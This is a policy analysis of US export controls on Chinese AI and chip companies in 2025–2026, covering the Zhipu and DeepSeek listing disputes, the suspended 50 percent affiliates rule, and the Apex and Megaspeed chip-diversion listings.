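The Zhipu listing depends on an inference that BIS did not spell out, that a company that advances AI also advances the PLA. There is a serious case for acting on this inference, because AI is a dual-use technology that can serve both civilians and soldiers. For example, a language model that summarises company reports can also summarise intelligence reports. In the Sophgo press release, BIS said that advanced AI could speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and could help with radar, jamming and signals intelligence.

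The PLA is also trying to use commercial models. The requests that McFaul and Bresnick examined covered data analysis, cyber attacks, propaganda and the coordination of unmanned vehicles. PLA units also sought American hardware. In May 2025, one laboratory asked for 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's commercial laboratories will slow the PLA, because those laboratories, not the government, build the country's best models. That argument gives officials a reason to act early, because an export restriction cannot take back a model that a company has already released.

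McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the evidence has limits. Public documents cannot show how widely the PLA uses these systems, and a request for a model does not prove that anyone delivered it or that it worked. Many of the requests required domestic technology. Still, the requests make it hard to argue that civilian AI research in China has no military value.

The argument applies to almost any capable AI company. Zhipu ranked second among Chinese developers of general-purpose models by 2024 revenue, with 6.6 percent of the market. If advanced research is enough for a listing, the market leader and most of the smaller firms with good models also qualified. BIS cannot list every company at once, and leaving some out does not make a listing wrong, but it did not say what set Zhipu apart.

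Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had used foreign companies' models to develop intelligence tools. If advancing China's military modernization is defined broadly enough, those foreign developers have done it too. Nobody would add them to the Entity List for that, which suggests that military usefulness alone is a poor test. The test also needs something like a military customer, work done to military requirements, or a company's refusal to stop the PLA from using its products when it could.

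Some people think Beijing can call on any Chinese company, which would distinguish Zhipu from a foreign laboratory. That is a reasonable argument for treating China as a special case, but it applies equally to every AI company in the country, so it supports country-wide chip controls better than it supports singling out Zhipu. McFaul and Bresnick's evidence also fits country-wide controls better, since they argue for restricting China's access to advanced computing in general. Dual-use potential is not one of the specific facts about Zhipu that the listing test requires, though BIS may have such facts.

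When Estevez announced the Zhipu listing, he called the Entity List a tool to "shape behavior". A company accused of supplying a PLA unit can stop and petition for removal. But the stated reason for listing Zhipu was advanced AI research that helps the military. Without knowing which research BIS meant, Zhipu could be sure it had stopped only if it gave up its main business.

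## Late 2025 to 2026: approved listings held back and a turn to chip diversion

In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to thousands of companies it had never named. Six weeks later, the Trump administration suspended that rule as part of a trade truce with China, and BIS added no companies to the list for at least eight months. In November 2026, BIS listed a subsidiary of the technology group Alibaba. BIS cited the risk of diversion, meaning that exported chips might reach buyers or uses the rules do not allow.

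### The 50 percent rule

Until September 2025, a listing covered the named company and its branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it until BIS found that firm and listed it too. For example, BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries two years after it listed their parent.

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by one listed company or by several together. The Treasury already used the same ownership test for financial sanctions.

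In an example from BIS, two listed companies own shares in Company C. Company A, which faces a presumption of denial for everything subject to the EAR, owns 35 percent, and Company B, which is listed on milder terms, owns 15 percent. Their shares add up to 50 percent, so the rule covers C, and exporters must follow A's stricter terms. If C owns half of Company D, the rule covers D too, although the listed companies' combined economic stake in D may be only a quarter.

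Exporters had to work out who owned their customers, and BIS could penalise them for a mistake even if they acted in good faith. An exporter who knew that a listed company owned part of a customer had to find out how large the stake was or apply for a licence, unless an exception applied. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) cites an estimate that the rule reached 20,000 companies in China alone. BIS expected the main change to bring only 170 more licence applications a year. It may have assumed that most sellers would drop such customers, or that most of these companies bought little from the United States.

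The rule restricted affiliates without requiring the committee to make a finding about each one. A firm half owned by SenseTime would face restrictions because it might pass goods to SenseTime, even if it had no connection to surveillance or the PLA. It could ask the committee for an exclusion, but it would have no stated grounds specific to the firm to rebut.

China announced new controls on rare-earth exports on 9 October, which Koren and Spicher describe as retaliation. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the United States would suspend the 50 percent rule for a year "in return for" China suspending its rare-earth licensing, as Kharon (2025) reports. China also agreed to end investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, according to Fortune (2025).

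BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took effect on 10 November 2025 and provided for the rule to return automatically a year later. Bessent announced in September 2026 that the truce would run to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the rule's suspension to the same date. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports that China extended its own suspensions by two months. In early December 2026 the rule therefore had no effect, and BIS could again restrict a separate subsidiary only by naming it.

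### Approvals that Commerce did not publish

The truce also seems to have stopped listings that officials had already approved. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the interagency committee had voted in 2025 to add DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. Reuters's two unnamed sources said Commerce had not published the listings because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

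Qi (2026) reports in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*, a Chinese account of the Reuters report, that the companies approved for listing included makers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and developers of AI models. One source said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had been trying to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. BIS did not answer Reuters directly, but said it used many tools every day, including the Entity List, against bad actors.

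The sources were anonymous, but the public record fits their account. Koren and Spicher, of the Washington think tank CSIS, calculated that BIS added to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It made no additions between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. The gap confirms that something had stopped the listings, but not which companies the committee had approved or how many.

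An approved listing does not restrict anyone until BIS publishes it, so an American seller could still send DeepSeek an ordinary office computer without a licence. The delay mattered less for the most powerful AI chips because country-wide controls already restricted them. If Reuters' sources are right, Commerce could block an approved addition in practice by not publishing it, which gave it more power than the voting rules suggest.

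Koren and Spicher criticise the pause because buyers trying to avoid export controls keep changing their intermediaries. Their example is Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name more than once, and BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024. If BIS stops updating the list, it will leave out more and more of these changes. American analysts quoted by Qi argued that the lack of new names reflected a wider failure by the administration to act on threats that export controls could have reduced.

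Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian objected to the planned listings, accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing the Entity List to contain Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The state newspaper also quoted experts who called the reported delay "a positive signal" for US-China relations.

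### The allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released a cheap reasoning model that it said could match the best American ones. BIS has never published a reason for listing it, and the committee's grounds are not publicly known. The closest thing to an official accusation came from a senior State Department official who spoke to Reuters anonymously in June 2025.

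The official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so, according to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*. The official added that this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to the company's models. This matters because the PLA can use DeepSeek's openly released models without the company's help or knowledge.

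The official's main public evidence was that PLA procurement records referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times, as TVB News' *US official* (2025) reports. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, according to the Taipei Times. Even if the count is correct, it does not show that DeepSeek had contracts with the PLA, since a PLA unit could ask another supplier to install one of DeepSeek's open models. McFaul and Bresnick's later study also found PLA requests for DeepSeek's models, so there is good evidence that the PLA wanted them, but no comparable public evidence that DeepSeek itself helped.

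The official also made accusations unrelated to military work. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, the official alleged that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls, had "large volumes" of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips, and shared user data with China's surveillance apparatus. DeepSeek does not appear to have answered the military allegation in public.

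In January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, repeated the claim of military use in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. He said that documents from Nvidia showed it had given DeepSeek extensive technical help (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). The documents covered 2024, and Moolenaar accepted that nothing public at that time had connected DeepSeek's technology to the PLA, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. He wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as "a legitimate commercial partner". The documents are good evidence of how DeepSeek improved its models, but little evidence of what it did for the armed forces.

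BIS had still not listed DeepSeek by early December 2026, although a senior official had accused the company of willingly helping the PLA and the committee had reportedly approved its listing.

### Alibaba and Baidu on the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon announced an updated Section 1260H list on 13 February 2026 and then rescinded the announcement, according to DLA Piper (2026). In June it published a list with new names, including Alibaba and the search and AI company Baidu.

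The Pentagon called Alibaba and Baidu military-civil fusion contributors because it found both affiliated with China's industry ministry, according to the Federal Register. The Pentagon also found both indirectly affiliated with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies. It did not explain what these affiliations were or mention a sale to the PLA. Both companies reject the label.

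In the same notice, the Pentagon publicly named CXMT, whose approved Entity List designation Commerce was reportedly holding back. It cited CXMT's state affiliations but did not call the company a military-civil fusion contributor. DeepSeek has no entry under its own name, but this does not rule out military ties, because the Pentagon's list covers only companies that operate in the United States.

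The Pentagon had less freedom to wait than Commerce because Congress requires it to publish its list every year until 2030. The list does not block exports, but the Pentagon may no longer hire contractors whose lobbyists also work for a listed company, and listed companies face a higher risk of Treasury limits on trading their shares (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

### Apex and Megaspeed

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule that added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. The other six were Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, and five firms linked to it.

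BIS listed all seven because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing goods, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). They now need a licence for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred, and it did not identify Alibaba as Apex's owner. Its reasons for listing Sophgo were broader and included weapons and surveillance.

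The public case is stronger against Megaspeed than against Apex. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing signs that Megaspeed might have sent restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Bot Mutiny found no report of charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. No one has publicly identified a diverted chip, whereas in the Sophgo case a matching chip was found inside a Huawei processor.

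*US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Singapore corporate records, reported by Bloomberg, on Apex's dealings with Megaspeed. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid the company up to nearly $474 million in advance that June. Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian unit as collateral and, according to customs records, began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment. A person close to Alibaba said the agreement let Alibaba rent computing power and that the payment was a deposit.

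The timing suggests that Alibaba's money helped pay for the chips, but it doesn't show where they went. If they stayed in Southeast Asian data centres and Alibaba's engineers used them over the internet, nobody diverted them to China. Such rentals were probably legal in 2024. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published four days before the listing, created new restrictions on overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS would have had little need for these restrictions if the existing rules had already covered such rentals.

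Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use every legal avenue to challenge the listing. The denial covers diversion but not remote use, so it could be true even if Alibaba trained models on Megaspeed's chips. A court challenge will be difficult because judges generally won't examine the evidence behind Entity List decisions. Stanciuc notes that it is unclear what BIS found about Apex in particular.

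The remote-access rule also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips sent to five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS also warned in the rule that it might list foreign companies that helped evade the new controls. The November listings therefore look like part of an effort to control how chips reach Chinese companies, whatever those companies use them for.

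Companies in Alibaba's group now appear on both US lists, for unrelated reasons. The Pentagon named the parent company over its affiliations with state bodies, and BIS named a subsidiary over chip diversion. The parent is still not on the Entity List. The 50 percent rule would not change that even if it were in force, because it extends restrictions from owners to the companies they own.

### Trade diplomacy and the strength of the evidence

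The events of 2025 and 2026 made it easier to believe Beijing's complaint that Washington uses export controls as a political weapon. Bessent openly described the suspension of the 50 percent rule as part of an exchange. A sceptic may wonder how serious the security reasons were if the government could trade away restrictions on thousands of companies for rare earths.

Delaying a listing for diplomatic reasons does not weaken the evidence for it. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, separates the committee's conclusion from the political decision not to act on it. The truce between Trump and Xi did not change whatever evidence the committee had about DeepSeek. Waiting can also serve security, because China controls minerals that American weapons makers need. An official could believe that DeepSeek helps the PLA and still decide not to list it, to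 avoid losing access to those minerals.

This defence of the delay is convincing, but it does not show that the evidence was strong, because the committee needs only reasonable cause and a majority vote to list a company. For an unpublished listing, outsiders lack even the one-sentence explanation that BIS gave for Zhipu. The delay also suggests that officials did not think the danger from DeepSeek was urgent enough to justify a new dispute with Beijing.

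The choice between military and diversion grounds cannot by itself explain why DeepSeek and Apex were treated differently, because officials had also accused DeepSeek of evading chip controls. Apex and Megaspeed were based outside China, and Megaspeed had been under investigation for two years. Either fact may have made those listings easier to publish. BIS published both despite the truce, which the two governments had extended two weeks before the Apex listing.
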